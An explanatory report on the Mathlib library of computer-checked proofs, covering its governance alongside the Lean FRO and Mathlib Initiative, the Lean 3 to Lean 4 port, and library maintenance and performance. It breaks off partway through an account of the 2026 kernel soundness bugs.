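# Mathlib and the Lean Focused Research Organization

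## What Mathlib and the Lean FRO are, and who decides what

Mathlib is a library of mathematics in which a computer has checked every proof. Its contributors write definitions, statements and proofs as code in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that checks whether the proofs are valid. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) is the nonprofit that develops Lean. Mathlib is the work of a largely volunteer community, which started it in 2017, six years before the FRO existed. Since 2025 a third body, the Mathlib Initiative, has paid people to support that community.

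Mathlib cannot run without Lean, and it is a big part of why mathematicians choose Lean over other proof assistants such as Rocq or Isabelle. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says Mathlib is his main reason for using Lean to verify his own research papers.

### What Lean checks

A proof in a journal leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof leaves out nothing. The mathematician Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof that someone, in practice a computer, has checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Here is a small one, the schoolbook identity for a difference of two squares:

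```
import Mathlib

theorem diff_of_squares {R : Type} [CommRing R] (a b : R) :
    (a + b) * (a - b) = a ^ 2 - b ^ 2 := by
  ring
```

The first line loads the library. The text from the theorem's name to the `:=` is the statement that the equation holds for any elements a and b of any commutative ring R (a system with addition, subtraction and multiplication that obey the usual laws). The proof comes after `by` and here is a single tactic. A tactic is a command that carries out one step of a proof, which may be a single rewrite or a long automated search. The tactic `ring` proves equations that follow from the laws of commutative rings alone. Without `ring`, the author would have to multiply out the brackets and cancel the middle terms one law at a time.

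Tactics are programs and can have bugs, so Lean doesn't rely on them to be correct. A tactic has to produce a complete proof in Lean's underlying logic, and a small part of Lean called the kernel does the final check. According to *The State of Lean* (De Moura, 2026), the kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++. A faulty tactic can fail or waste the user's time, but it can't make a correct kernel accept a false theorem.

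According to Lean's home page, the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness", but de Moura, who created the language, promises less. He advises users to export important proofs and check them with several independently written kernels, since one bug is unlikely to affect them all. In August 2026 he published a postmortem on a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, the kind of bug that could let a false proof through.

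The square brackets around `CommRing R` tell Lean to check that `R` is a commutative ring without the user having to say so. If someone applies the theorem to the integers 7 and 3, Lean checks that the integers form a commutative ring by typeclass inference, an automatic search through facts of this sort registered in the library. If the user tries the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), the search fails because they have no negatives, and Lean rejects the step. The search can also chain facts together. *The Lean Mathematical Library* (mathlib Community, 2020), a paper by 73 contributors under a collective name, gives the real numbers as an example. They count as a normed space, a metric space, a uniform space and a topological space, so theorems about any of these apply to them without further argument.

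None of this machinery can check whether a statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. The statement looks right and compiles. But the theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. No proof of the statement will compile, but Lean doesn't flag the statement itself as a mistake, so a reader who knows the mathematics has to notice.

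### What the library adds

Stating a theorem from current research requires first defining every concept it uses, and those definitions depend on others. The same Xena post describes an attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, in Lean. The statement alone needed more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, because Mathlib did not yet have all the concepts involved. Anyone who wants to trust the statement has to trust that code too. With a good library, people don't have to write such definitions themselves and have much less to check.

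De Moura launched Lean in 2013. He recalls in *How the Lean language brings math to coding and coding to math* that he aimed to bridge the gap between provers that search for proofs automatically and provers that people steer by hand. Lean 3 came out in January 2017. That summer, much of the language's core library moved out of Lean's repository and became the base of Mathlib, which was run by Lean's users. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl, then at Carnegie Mellon University, led the project at first. The mathlib Community report that Mathlib grew from 15,000 to 140,000 lines in a little over two years, with 11 maintainers managing the contributions. A smaller core library of 19,000 lines stayed with Lean. The split left Lean's developers in charge of the core library and its users in charge of Mathlib, an arrangement that has continued beyond Lean 3.

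Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026) counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions from 770 contributors as of August 2026, though Lean generated many of these entries automatically. The library now has about 2.5 million lines of code. Line counts vary depending on which files are included. When members of the Lean community (2025) compared two totals that disagreed, the likely explanation was that one included every file in the repository.

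Mathlib is one integrated library rather than a collection of separate packages. Rothgang explains that any part of mathematics may turn out to be useful in combination with any other, so the parts have to be compatible. Contributors prefer very general definitions for the same reason. According to the Lean community's *Mathlib's values* page, the library's calculus works over the p-adic numbers as well as the reals, its algebraic geometry allows coefficients in any commutative ring, and its manifolds may have infinitely many dimensions. Contributors also try to assume as little as possible in each theorem. For example, dropping an unneeded compactness assumption saves work even for people whose spaces are compact, since they no longer have to prove compactness.

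This generality makes Mathlib harder for newcomers to use. For instance, Mathlib has no separate definition of a vector space, so users have to know to write one as a module over a field. The community says it aims to make the library accessible to people who don't formalize mathematics, and concedes that much work remains.

### Who runs Mathlib

To add the theorem above to Mathlib, its author would open a pull request, a proposed change to the code that other people review before it goes in. This one would not be accepted, because Mathlib already has the identity under the name `sq_sub_sq`. For a new result, the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* describes a process that starts with automated tests, which compile the change together with the rest of the library. The main version of Mathlib may not contain `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. After the tests, people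 read the change.

Anyone may comment on a pull request. Reviewers, a smaller group, can mark it as ready, which helps the maintainers decide where to look first. Only maintainers can give final approval, after which a bot puts the change in a queue and merges it. A maintainer who wants only small corrections may let the contributor merge the change herself. By Rothgang's count, there are 28 maintainers and 32 other reviewers, and about a third of merged pull requests had a reviewer's recommendation first.

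Because the kernel checks the proofs, reviewers can focus mostly on definitions, where mistakes like the Fermat one can go unnoticed. They also ask whether a theorem could be more general, whether the code will slow the library down, and whether it will be easy to repair later. Ease of repair matters because the maintainers agree to look after accepted code indefinitely.

Current maintainers invite new ones, and anyone may nominate a candidate. According to the Lean community's *Mathlib maintainers* page, terms last two years and are expected to be renewed unless someone has become inactive or wants to leave. *mathlib organization* (Commelin 2022), which announced the reorganization that produced most of the present structure, compares the maintainers to journal editors. Until then, 25 maintainers shared all the work, including reviewing pull requests, moderating the chat, running the website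 and discussing funding. Nobody could take on one of these jobs without the rest, so each new appointment was a weightier decision than it needed to be, and much of the discussion went on in a private channel. The reorganization created a separate reviewer role and filled it with nine people, then two more. In the four years since, the number of maintainers has hardly changed, and almost all the growth has been among reviewers.

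The same reorganization created an admin team, which members of all the community's teams elect every year with equal votes. According to the Lean community's *Admin team* page, it has general oversight of the community and of the Mathlib project, but its specific duties are procedural. It coordinates the other teams, decides how the community should make a given decision, and finds a way to proceed when people can't reach consensus. It does not decide which theorems go into Mathlib. Rothgang describes the day-to-day practice as seeking consensus where possible and avoiding majority votes.

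### The Lean FRO

De Moura and Sebastian Ullrich, a computer scientist who had worked on Lean since 2015, founded the Lean FRO in July 2023. Lean FRO's *Mission* (2023), the announcement dated 25 July, describes a nonprofit with a five-year mission to make Lean scale better, make it easier to use, automate more of proving, and make the language self-sustaining. The first named funders were the Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin.

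A focused research organization is a team with a fixed goal, usually a piece of infrastructure that a field needs but no university group or company is well placed to build. Convergent Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021, sets up and runs such teams, including the Lean FRO. De Moura is the Lean FRO's chief architect and Ullrich its head of engineering. The remit in its *Vision* covers the language, its tools and documentation, and its spread into new fields, but not authority over Mathlib's contents.

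The FRO has since received more money. Alex Gerko, who founded the trading firm XTX Markets, gave it $5 million in July 2025. De Moura has assigned this to a three-year program on the user's side of Lean, including an online workbench and tools for writing papers that mix prose with checked code. Harmonic, an AI company whose prover relies on Lean to verify its answers, announced its gift in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*. Amazon made a donation in July 2026. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* describes it as long-term support and the largest single donation in the FRO's history, which would make it larger than Gerko's. Lean FRO's *About* page states that De Moura, its chief architect, also holds a post at Amazon Web Services, so the FRO's largest donor also employs him.

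### The Mathlib Initiative

The other $5 million of Gerko's 2025 gift went to Mathlib. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* describes the money's purpose as widening and deepening the mathematics in the library and adding functionality, including definitions useful for programming. A loose community of volunteers can't easily employ anyone, so Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that runs programs on behalf of donors, provided a legal home for the funds. The Mathlib Initiative officially launched in September 2025.

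Massot (2025) opened a public thread, *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion*, for questions, and one participant asked what kind of organization the Initiative was. Oliver Nash, a maintainer, replied that it is legally a program of Renaissance Philanthropy and can remain one indefinitely or become an independent nonprofit. He suggested thinking of it in practice as a group whose job is to support Mathlib and its maintainers. Another participant remarked that help with payroll and contracts must be nice. Patrick Massot, also a maintainer, answered that it was indispensable: "Nobody here is competent to do that or even willing to learn."

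Johan Commelin, who now directs the Initiative, said that the maintainers would continue to make decisions about the library. Chris Hughes, a member of the community, still worried that most outsiders would assume the Initiative was in charge, because it would be the only legal entity with "Mathlib" in its name. His worry is reasonable because some people belong to both the Initiative and the maintainer group.

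### Who works for whom

In mid-2026, eight of the 28 maintainers worked for the FRO or the Initiative. Kim Morrison, Kyle Miller and Julia Markus Himmel were at the FRO, and Commelin, Nash, Anne Baanen, Adam Topaz and Bryan Gin-ge Chen were at the Initiative. A ninth maintainer, Michael Rothgang, lists both the Initiative and the University of Bonn as affiliations. Commelin was a research engineer at the FRO before he became the Initiative's director.

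Staff of the Initiative submit their work by pull request like everyone else. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's job advertisement *Mathlib Initiative, Metaprogrammer*, the reviewers will be colleagues at the Initiative or members of the wider community, especially the maintainers. Five or six maintainers are on the Initiative's staff, so the person who approves a staff member's change may well be a colleague.

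In January 2026 the admin team had nine members, including de Moura, Ullrich and Morrison from the FRO, along with Commelin and Nash. People who now work for the two paid bodies made up a majority of that team, though they are a minority of the maintainers. De Moura's seat is in line with Commelin's 2022 plan, which suggested bringing in people from Microsoft Research, where de Moura then worked. The seat gives him a say in procedure, but neither he nor Ullrich is a maintainer, so neither can approve a change to Mathlib.

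The people involved are aware that they hold several roles. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, October 2026) argues for a careful, coordinated approach to formalization with AI. Its seven authors include Morrison from the FRO and Commelin, Nash and Topaz from the Initiative, and they state that they speak for none of their organizations.

The FRO makes decisions about the language, sets its roadmap and employs its core developers. The maintainers decide what enters Mathlib. The FRO and the Initiative each hire and direct their own staff. The community can submit requests to the Initiative through a public task list. Nash has promised that the Initiative will consider every request, but warned that it will close some good ones as out of scope. The FRO decides whether to make changes to Lean that break Mathlib, but the maintainers have taken responsibility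 for keeping the library compatible with each new version.

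## How Mathlib was moved from Lean 3 to Lean 4

The biggest break between Lean and Mathlib came before the FRO existed. Lean 4 used nearly the same logic as Lean 3, and a user would have noticed little difference in the kernel, but it could not run Lean 3 code. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) calls Lean 4 a distinct language for all practical purposes. Lean 4 had a new syntax, different names and definitions in its core library, and a completely new way of writing tactics. Even importing proofs that Lean 3 had already checked was difficult. Gabriel Ebner, who wrote an early import tool, found that Lean 4 rejected some old definitions because of subtle changes in its type checker, such as in how it handled large numbers.

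The community still wanted to move, partly because Lean's developers had used lessons from Mathlib in the new design. They rebuilt typeclass inference, which Mathlib uses constantly. They also improved `simp`, a tactic that simplifies expressions by rewriting them with known theorems. Lean 3 searched for theorems that might apply by looking up the first constant in an expression. Lean 4's index uses much more of the expression's shape, so `simp` wastes less time on theorems that can't apply. Lean 4 also had a better way to define structures that inherit from several others, which are common throughout algebra.

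### Freeze, mix or translate

In January 2021, Lau (2021) asked in a community chat discussion titled *mathlib* whether a Lean 4 version of the library existed yet. Mario Carneiro replied that a port was premature and that people should experiment with single files. Eric Wieser saw three ways to port the library eventually: make the same code run in both versions of Lean, freeze the Lean 3 library while people rewrote it, or automate the translation.

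Daniel Selsam roughly estimated that a freeze would last about two working weeks if 100 people shared 50,000 theorems and each theorem took ten minutes to port. Johan Commelin objected that nobody can port a file before the files it depends on, so 100 people could not all work at once. He also doubted that 100 people would give up two full weeks. He thought it more likely that ten people would work for 20 weeks, which is the same amount of labor, but he didn't have 20 free weeks himself.

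Wieser worried that without a freeze the Lean 3 library would grow faster than anyone could port it. It grew from just over 700,000 lines in December 2021 to 910,000 in June 2022. Carneiro thought a port would take far too long for everyone else to stop work, and he expected new contributions to shift to Lean 4 on their own once enough of the library was there. The community agreed with Carneiro and kept mathlib3 (the Lean 3 version) open until very late, so any translation program would have to run repeatedly as the library changed.

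### How Mathport worked

Carneiro and Selsam wrote most of that program, Mathport. The Lean community's *Update on mathport (Dec 2021)* (2021) describes Mathport's two loosely connected parts.

Binport, largely Selsam's work, translated Lean 3's compiled files into equivalents for Lean 4. When Lean checks a source file, it saves the resulting definitions and theorems in a compiled binary file that other files can import. By December 2021, Binport could translate the whole library. A user could import algebraic geometry into Lean 4 and look up the definition of a scheme, but could not read or edit the source code there.

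The community largely rejected the option of leaving the old mathematics in Lean 3 and writing new material in Lean 4, which it considered complicated and fragile. Lean 3 files would not have been able to import Lean 4 files, so nobody could have moved a file to Lean 4 without also moving everything that depended on it. Rob Lewis had already warned that newcomers would struggle to understand such a hybrid.

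Synport, which was largely Carneiro's work, translated the source text. Lean users can add new notation within a file, so an outside program can't reliably parse it. Synport therefore had Lean 3 read each file and output its syntax tree, a structured record of the text's parts and how they fit together. It then combined the tree with binport's output to write a Lean 4 source file. The aim was an imperfect draft that a person could finish more easily than they could translate the file from scratch. A full run took about three and a half hours and 32 gigabytes of memory, and in December 2021 hardly any of the resulting files compiled.

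Names were one source of trouble. Lean 3 wrote nearly everything in lower case with underscores, while Mathlib's Lean 4 convention capitalizes types and properties. So `ne_zero`, the property of not being zero, became `NeZero`, and a theorem about it became `neZero_iff`. Mathport applied the convention automatically but often got such theorem names wrong. A person could correct it with one line:

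```
#align ne_zero_iff neZero_iff
```

On its next run, Mathport would use the new name in every file that mentioned the old one.

Definitions with matching names in Lean 3 and Lean 4 were not always equivalent. At first, Mathport checked whether Lean could confirm that the two definitions were equal by unfolding them. If not, Mathport made its own copy of the old definition, added a small x to the name, and used the copy from then on. This kept the types correct but left the translated files full of marked names. In October 2022 the developers changed the default so that Mathport accepted the names people had chosen, even where the types did not fit. According to Mathport's README, many theorems in the binary version were broken or reduced to stubs as a result. This was a reasonable trade because people were about to start editing the source files in large numbers and needed the binaries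 less.

### Tactics first

Mathport did not translate the programs behind Mathlib's tactics, which came to about 20,000 lines of code in early 2021. The way tactics are written had changed too much between the two versions, and a literal translation would have been poor Lean 4 code anyway. But most proofs could not run without the tactics. Carneiro wrote out the syntax of every mathlib3 tactic by hand so that Lean 4 could read a translated proof even if some of its tactics were missing. When Lean 4 reached a missing tactic, it stopped with a "not implemented" error, and the list of these errors served as a to-do list. Tactics also depended on some mathematics. The `ring` tactic, for example, needs the definition of a ring, so people built a small library by hand for the tactics to use.

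In *porting progress*, a chat thread that ran from March to June 2022, a newcomer to Lean asked how the port was going. Arthur Paulino answered that metaprogramming was the bottleneck for the community's side of the work (Paulino, 2022). Few people knew how to do it in Lean 4, and volunteers were still writing the book that would teach them.

### From Mathport's output to merged code

One of the files that people ported contains basic facts about continued fractions, which are fractions whose denominators contain further fractions, and so on. One of its theorems says that a continued fraction has ended at position n exactly when the sequence of terms behind it has. The two versions, with their arguments left out, are:

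```
-- Lean 3
theorem generalized_continued_fraction.terminated_at_iff_s_terminated_at :
    g.terminated_at n ↔ g.s.terminated_at n

-- Lean 4
theorem GenContFract.terminatedAt_iff_s_terminatedAt :
    g.TerminatedAt n ↔ g.s.TerminatedAt n
```

The mathematics is the same in both versions, but some names differ. In Lean 4, `TerminatedAt` is capitalized because it is a property, but it starts with a lowercase letter inside a theorem's name. Mathport usually got such theorem names wrong when the property's name had more than one word. No convention would turn `generalized_continued_fraction` into `GenContFract`, so a person must have chosen the abbreviation. To look up a term in a sequence, the Lean 3 page *Basic Translation Lemmas Between Functions Defined for Continued Fractions* uses `nth`, and the Lean 4 page of the same title uses `get?`.

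The porting guide on mathlib's wiki set out the steps for porting a file. A volunteer waited until other people had ported everything the file imported, then claimed it on a shared list. She copied Mathport's output into a new branch and committed it without edits, so that reviewers could see what she changed afterwards. Then she repaired the file until it compiled, usually with the Lean 3 original open beside it, and added `#align` lines for any names she had corrected. Her pull request recorded which version of the mathlib3 file she had worked from.

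Morrison, writing as semorrison (2022), kept a list of repairs to code about lists and multisets that September. A multiset is a list whose order doesn't matter. One of the definitions says that a multiset has no duplicates if the list behind it has none:

```
-- Mathport's output
Quot.liftOn s Nodupₓ fun s t p => propext p.nodup_iff

-- after repair
Quot.liftOn s List.Nodup fun _ _ p => propext p.nodup_iff
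```

Mathport added a small x to names, as in `Nodupₓ`, when definitions didn't match. This line is part of the definition of `Nodup` for multisets, so if Morrison had just deleted the x, the definition would have referred to itself. The repaired line uses the version for lists instead. The underscores replace two unused variables, which Mathlib's automatic style checks would have flagged.

Proofs needed more work. Mathport often wrote `induction'`, a mathlib3 tactic for proof by induction that nobody had yet rebuilt:

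```
-- Mathport's output
induction' l with b l ih
· cases h

-- after repair
induction l with
| nil => cases h
```

The repair uses Lean 4's built-in `induction`, which labels each case (here, the empty list). By June 2023 volunteers had also rebuilt `induction'`, so people porting later files could keep it. In another entry on the same list, `simp` failed to use a theorem that had worked in Lean 3, and Morrison got around this by giving `simp` access to its full set of theorems.

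Changes in the language itself made some repairs necessary. When a Lean 3 user put a natural number where a real number belonged, Lean inserted a general conversion function called `coe`. Lean 4 instead inserts the specific function for that conversion, `Nat.cast`, so theorems that used `coe` had to use `Nat.cast`. Other theorems served only to show that two ways of writing a conversion meant the same thing. In Lean 4 both sides were identical, so volunteers could delete these theorems.

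### Two libraries at once

The preparation became a coordinated effort in October and November 2022. On 11 November, Morrison announced in *mathlib4 porting status* (2022) that porting had started and asked for many more volunteers. A script listed the files that were ready to port, starting with those that the most other files depended on.

By then the community had to keep two libraries in sync. Each ported mathlib3 file got a notice at the top that any change to it required a matching pull request to mathlib4, the Lean 4 version. One automatic update added the notice to eleven files. Morrison also made the script warn about ported files that had changed in mathlib3 since someone last compared the two versions. If the two libraries' needs conflicted, mathlib4's would take priority.

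Morrison made a rough estimate of how long the port would take by assuming that every file needed three days and that volunteers worked on as many files at once as they could. The total would then depend on the longest chain of files in which each imports the one before. The chain leading to the topology of the real numbers had 75 files, which would take about eight months. Commelin then found a chain of 162 files leading to the Borel–Cantelli lemma in probability, which would take 16 months at the same rate. Morrison replied that many of the imports in that chain were dubious, and others began looking for ones they could remove.

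Baanen and colleagues estimate that the port moved about a million lines of Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4 in ten months, or roughly a dozen files a day.

On 22 June 2023, with more than 90% of the library ported, the maintainers announced a freeze on new material in mathlib3. Kudryashov (2023) wrote in *Freeze of mathlib3* that pull requests that were ready for review and passed the automated tests by 14 July would be considered individually, with no promise of acceptance. The rest would stay open with the label "too-late" to remind their authors to move them to mathlib4. New mathematics was welcome in mathlib4, but reorganizing existing material had to wait until the port was over. In 2021, Commelin had recalled that Johannes Hölzl, one of Mathlib's first leaders, used to warn that people who mix porting with redesign fail at both.

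On 22 July the maintainers marked both libraries "port-complete". In *Mathlib is open for refactoring!*, Morrison (2023) wrote, "I'm somewhat amazed that we got there!" Quite a few mathlib3 pull requests that had met the deadline still needed merging and porting to Lean 4, and much of the documentation was out of date.

### The porting notes, and who paid

Volunteers had kept up the pace partly by putting off problems. When a faithful translation didn't work, they used a workaround and explained it in a code comment called a porting note. Some notes recorded proofs that had stopped working, and others recorded small inconveniences, such as an argument that Lean 3 had filled in automatically but the author now had to write out.

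Morrison (2023), in *triage of "Porting notes"*, counted around 7,500 porting notes in June 2023 and called them significant technical debt, meaning shortcuts that someone would have to fix later. Baanen and colleagues put the number at well over 5,000 at the end of the port. Pietro Monticone classified the notes in early 2024, and Baanen, Morrison and Commelin dealt with over two thirds of them in the first three months of 2025. Many were obsolete by then because newer versions of Lean 4 had fixed the underlying problem. About 1,500 remained in August 2025.

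The port was finished three days before the FRO announced itself and two years before the Mathlib Initiative began, so neither organization was responsible for it. Microsoft employed de Moura while he was developing Lean 4, but the community moved the library, and many of its members had other jobs. In 2021 Commelin thought he could spare three full weeks for a port, and considered himself an exception. But the FRO probably paid for much of the work to clear the notes that volunteers had left, since *Growing Mathlib* lists Baanen and Commelin under the FRO, and Morrison works there too.

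## How a growing library is kept working, and what the FRO contributes

Clearing the porting notes was a one-time job, but most of Mathlib's upkeep grows with the library. Mathlib grew from 15,000 lines in 2017 to just over 700,000 at the end of 2021. The Lean FRO's roadmap for 2024–25 gives 1.56 million lines for June 2024. Baanen and colleagues give 1.9 million for August 2025, and de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, gives 2.5 million for October 2026. Taken at face value, these figures put Mathlib's growth at about 24,000 lines a month from June 2024 to August 2025 and about 43,000 a month from then to October 2026. Rounding alone can't explain the difference, but a change in which files people counted might.

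Theorems in Mathlib need upkeep after they are merged because contributors constantly generalize definitions, rename theorems and reorganize files. Since Mathlib is a single library, anyone who changes a definition must repair every proof in it that the change breaks. Mathlib had about 36,000 lines per maintainer in mid-2022 and now has about 89,000.

### The review queue

Baanen and colleagues counted about 1,500 open pull requests in August 2025. Many were not ready for review, because their authors still had to make changes or because they depended on other unmerged work. In its roadmap for October 2025 to September 2026, the Mathlib Initiative reported about 300 pull requests awaiting review, with a median wait of around two weeks. The Initiative considered this backlog the main constraint on Mathlib's growth.

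One pull request in the queue that August added free monads, a construction for describing programs with side effects, in 696 new lines across five files. When someone opens a pull request, a script labels it by subject. Reviewers list their interests in a shared file, and a second program, still experimental in 2025, uses the list to suggest a reviewer. A third script posts a summary of renamed theorems, changed imports and any new technical debt. If a reviewer asks for changes, the pull request leaves the queue until the author has dealt with them. The free monads pull request had received 146 comments, and two reviewers had recommended it. After 66 days in review, it had nobody assigned to it and was still waiting for a maintainer's final approval.

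GitHub, the site that hosts Mathlib's code, shows when a pull request last changed but not how long it has waited in total. Even a bystander's comment resets the date. So Commelin and Rothgang built a dashboard that adds up the time each pull request has spent in review. Its goal, according to Rothgang's *Scaling mathlib* (2025), is to get every pull request a timely response. The dashboard also generates a public page, *The mathlib review queue*, where the Lean community invites anyone to help.

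The Initiative planned to add a professional editorial team of research mathematicians to sort incoming pull requests, do some first reviews and send the rest to the right experts. Its target was for 90% of review rounds to get a reply within a week by September 2026. This was ambitious, given that about half of pull requests had been waiting two weeks or more, and it is unclear whether the Initiative met it. Even if it did, contributors may still wait months for a merge, because the one-week limit restarts each time an author resubmits and a pull request could go through many rounds.

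Contributors can also use AI to write code much faster than volunteers can review it. Baanen and colleagues see review partly as a way to teach newcomers how to design a library. Reviewing a beginner's code may train a future reviewer, but probably not if the beginner just pastes the comments into a chatbot. Mathlib requires contributors to disclose when they have used AI on a pull request, which at least helps reviewers decide how to spend their time.

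### Changing code without breaking it

Renaming a theorem would normally break every proof that uses the old name. Lean avoids this with a deprecation system, which keeps the old name working for a while but warns anyone who uses it. For example, `if_pos` is the theorem that "if P then a else b" equals a when P is true. *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's release notes for that September's version, lists its new name as `ite_eq_left`. Proofs that use `if_pos` still compile, with a warning that gives the new name. Mathlib deprecates the old names of its own theorems in the same way, usually keeping them for several months.

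Renaming files is harder, because Lean reads a file's imports before it can issue deprecation warnings. Mathlib therefore keeps a file under the old name, and a linter shows users what to import instead. A linter is a program that looks for problems in code that may still compile. In August 2025, Mathlib had 26 linters of its own that checked each command as Lean processed it, and ten more from its dependencies. Another 17 checked the finished library.

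Some linters look for proofs that work now but are likely to break later. Consider these two steps:

```
simp at h
rw [add_comm] at h
```

Suppose a proof uses `simp` to simplify an assumption called `h`, drawing on whatever suitable theorems Lean has available, and then uses `rw` to swap the two sides of a sum in the result. If someone later adds a theorem that lets `simp` remove the sum, `rw` will have nothing to swap and the proof will fail, even though nobody changed it. A linter flags this combination, and the author can fix it by giving `simp` a fixed list of theorems. Another linter flags assumptions that a proof never uses. For example, if a theorem assumes that n is positive but the proof doesn't need this, deleting the assumption makes the theorem more general.

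Downstream projects, separate bodies of Lean code that depend on Mathlib, can use the same linters. But their owners have to keep up with Mathlib's changes themselves, and do so at different times. If two projects use different versions of Mathlib, a third can't depend on both. The Initiative's roadmap included shared standards and tools to help projects update together.

Mathlib has to keep up with Lean, which has a new version about once a month. *Lean 4.37.0-rc1* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, describes a release candidate from 18 November, for instance. To avoid adapting to a month of changes at once, the community maintains a branch of Mathlib that it tests against Lean's nightly builds. If a new build breaks something, contributors can repair it before the official release, and the FRO learns of the problem while the change is still under development.

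When the only repair is an awkward workaround, they mark it with an adaptation note, much like the porting notes from the move to Lean 4. When there is no simple repair, they turn the old behavior back on with a compatibility flag. Every week, a script posts the total numbers of these notes and flags in the community's chat. Baanen and colleagues worry that this encourages people to fix only the problems it counts. The community keeps a separate discussion thread for other problems, such as folders whose organization no longer makes sense.

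A change in August 2026 shows why such flags are useful. Before Lean applies a theorem, it may have to unfold definitions to check that two types match. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describes a new default that makes Lean unfold less in some of these checks. This should help large projects scale better, but `simp` and other tactics may fail to apply theorems that worked before. Users can restore the old behavior with one option, preferably only where they need it. If a theorem that Mathlib generates automatically stops working, the release notes advise fixing the problem where the theorem is generated, since the error may appear somewhere else.

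### Making Mathlib compile faster

Typeclass inference slows down as Mathlib grows. One of the largest improvements came from changing how Mathlib describes ordered algebraic structures.

A commutative monoid is a set with a multiplication that is associative and commutative and has an identity. An ordered commutative monoid also has an order that multiplication respects. In the positive whole numbers, for example, 2 ≤ 3 implies 2 × 5 ≤ 3 × 5. Mathlib used to combine the monoid and the order in a single typeclass, `OrderedCommMonoid`. It needed another class for monoids with a linear order, in which any two elements can be compared. Groups, which are monoids with inverses, needed two more. Each new algebraic structure could require another class for each kind of order.

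These classes slowed down proofs that had nothing to do with order. To find out whether something was a commutative monoid, Lean would also check whether it was an ordered monoid, an ordered group and so on, since any of these would prove that it was. Lean reports failure only after trying every route, so a failed search can delay a tactic that needs the result before trying another approach.

Yuyang Zhao split the combined classes into separate parts:

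```
-- before
[OrderedCommMonoid M]

-- after
[CommMonoid M] [PartialOrder M] [IsOrderedMonoid M]
```

The last part requires the multiplication to respect the order. An author who needs a group instead of a monoid now changes only the first part, and one who needs a linear order changes only the second. Lean runs three smaller searches instead of one large one, and if one fails, it can cancel the others. Typeclass inference time fell by 20%, and Mathlib as a whole compiled 6% faster, but theorem statements are longer. Mathlib had used the combined classes because they were concise, but the move to Lean 4 changed how much they affected speed.

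Anne Baanen made a similar change to the classes for functions that preserve algebraic structure. It sped up typeclass inference by 33% and let the library build with 19% fewer processor instructions.

Contributors need reliable measurements to notice when a change makes Mathlib slower. In *Mathlib Announcements*, a chat thread started by van Doorn (2025), Joscha Mennicken announced in December 2025 that a system called radar had replaced the old benchmarking server. Contributors can use radar to test a pull request before anyone merges it. In January 2026, a new processor, rather than faster code, cut the time for a full run from 25.5 minutes to 14.

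### What the FRO has delivered

The FRO helps Mathlib mostly by improving Lean. It has published four roadmaps since 2023, and some of the same projects come up repeatedly:

| Project | Roadmaps (by starting year) | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Module system | 2023, 2024, 2025 | Released |
| Shared build caches | 2023, 2024, 2025 | Released |
| Benchmarking | 2023, 2024, 2025 | In use for Mathlib |
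| `grind` tactic | 2024, 2025, 2026 | Released, with more features planned |
| Code formatter | 2023, 2025, 2026 | Planned |
| Cached typeclass inference | 2026 | Prototype |
| Debugger | 2023 | No current plans |

The module system separates what a file makes available to other files from details that only it needs. If someone changes one of those details, Lean doesn't have to recompile everything that imports the file. Build caches let users download compiled files instead of compiling them themselves. The `grind` tactic keeps track of which expressions are equal, looks for theorems that apply to them, and passes some of the work to specialized solvers, such as one for arithmetic.

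In its first roadmap, for 2023–24, the Lean FRO concentrated on small annoyances for users and on the basic tools that a programming language needs. Kim Morrison worked on automated tests to warn the FRO's developers when a proposed change to Lean would break Mathlib. The FRO also wanted to measure how many times longer a proof is in Lean than in prose. This ratio was often above 20, and the FRO hoped to reduce it to 5. In *Lean FRO Year 1 in Review*, the FRO said that it couldn't calculate the ratio reliably and was looking for a different measure.

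The same review acknowledged that Mathlib had suffered several regressions (changes that made things worse) and a backlog of technical debt. The FRO responded by changing Lean's architecture and adding expert staff. Its 2024–25 roadmap had a separate section on Mathlib, with plans to improve the pull request process and to reduce technical debt enough for the library to grow to 10 million lines. When the FRO wrote its 2025–26 roadmap, the Initiative was about to take on review, and the FRO's plans for Mathlib were mainly about technical debt and benchmarking.

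The current roadmap covers only September 2026 to February 2027, because the Lean FRO thinks its field is changing too fast to plan a year ahead. The main improvement planned for Mathlib is faster typeclass inference, which would reuse the results of earlier searches instead of repeating them. The prototype shows significant gains across all of Mathlib. The FRO also plans to expand its tests for whether changes to Lean break or slow down other projects. It is investing more in tools for AI agents and in its own AI projects.

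Users have repeatedly asked for a debugger, which the FRO originally hoped to start in its second or third year. In its current roadmap, the FRO declines to build one, saying that AI agents are already very good at isolating bugs and that its compiler engineers have more important things to do. The decision matters more to people who program Mathlib's tactics, especially if they don't use AI agents, than to people who only write proofs, for whom it makes little difference.

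### The kernel bugs of 2026

In July 2026 people found two bugs that could make Lean's kernel accept a false theorem. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the FRO released a fix on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already fool Lean in cruder ways.

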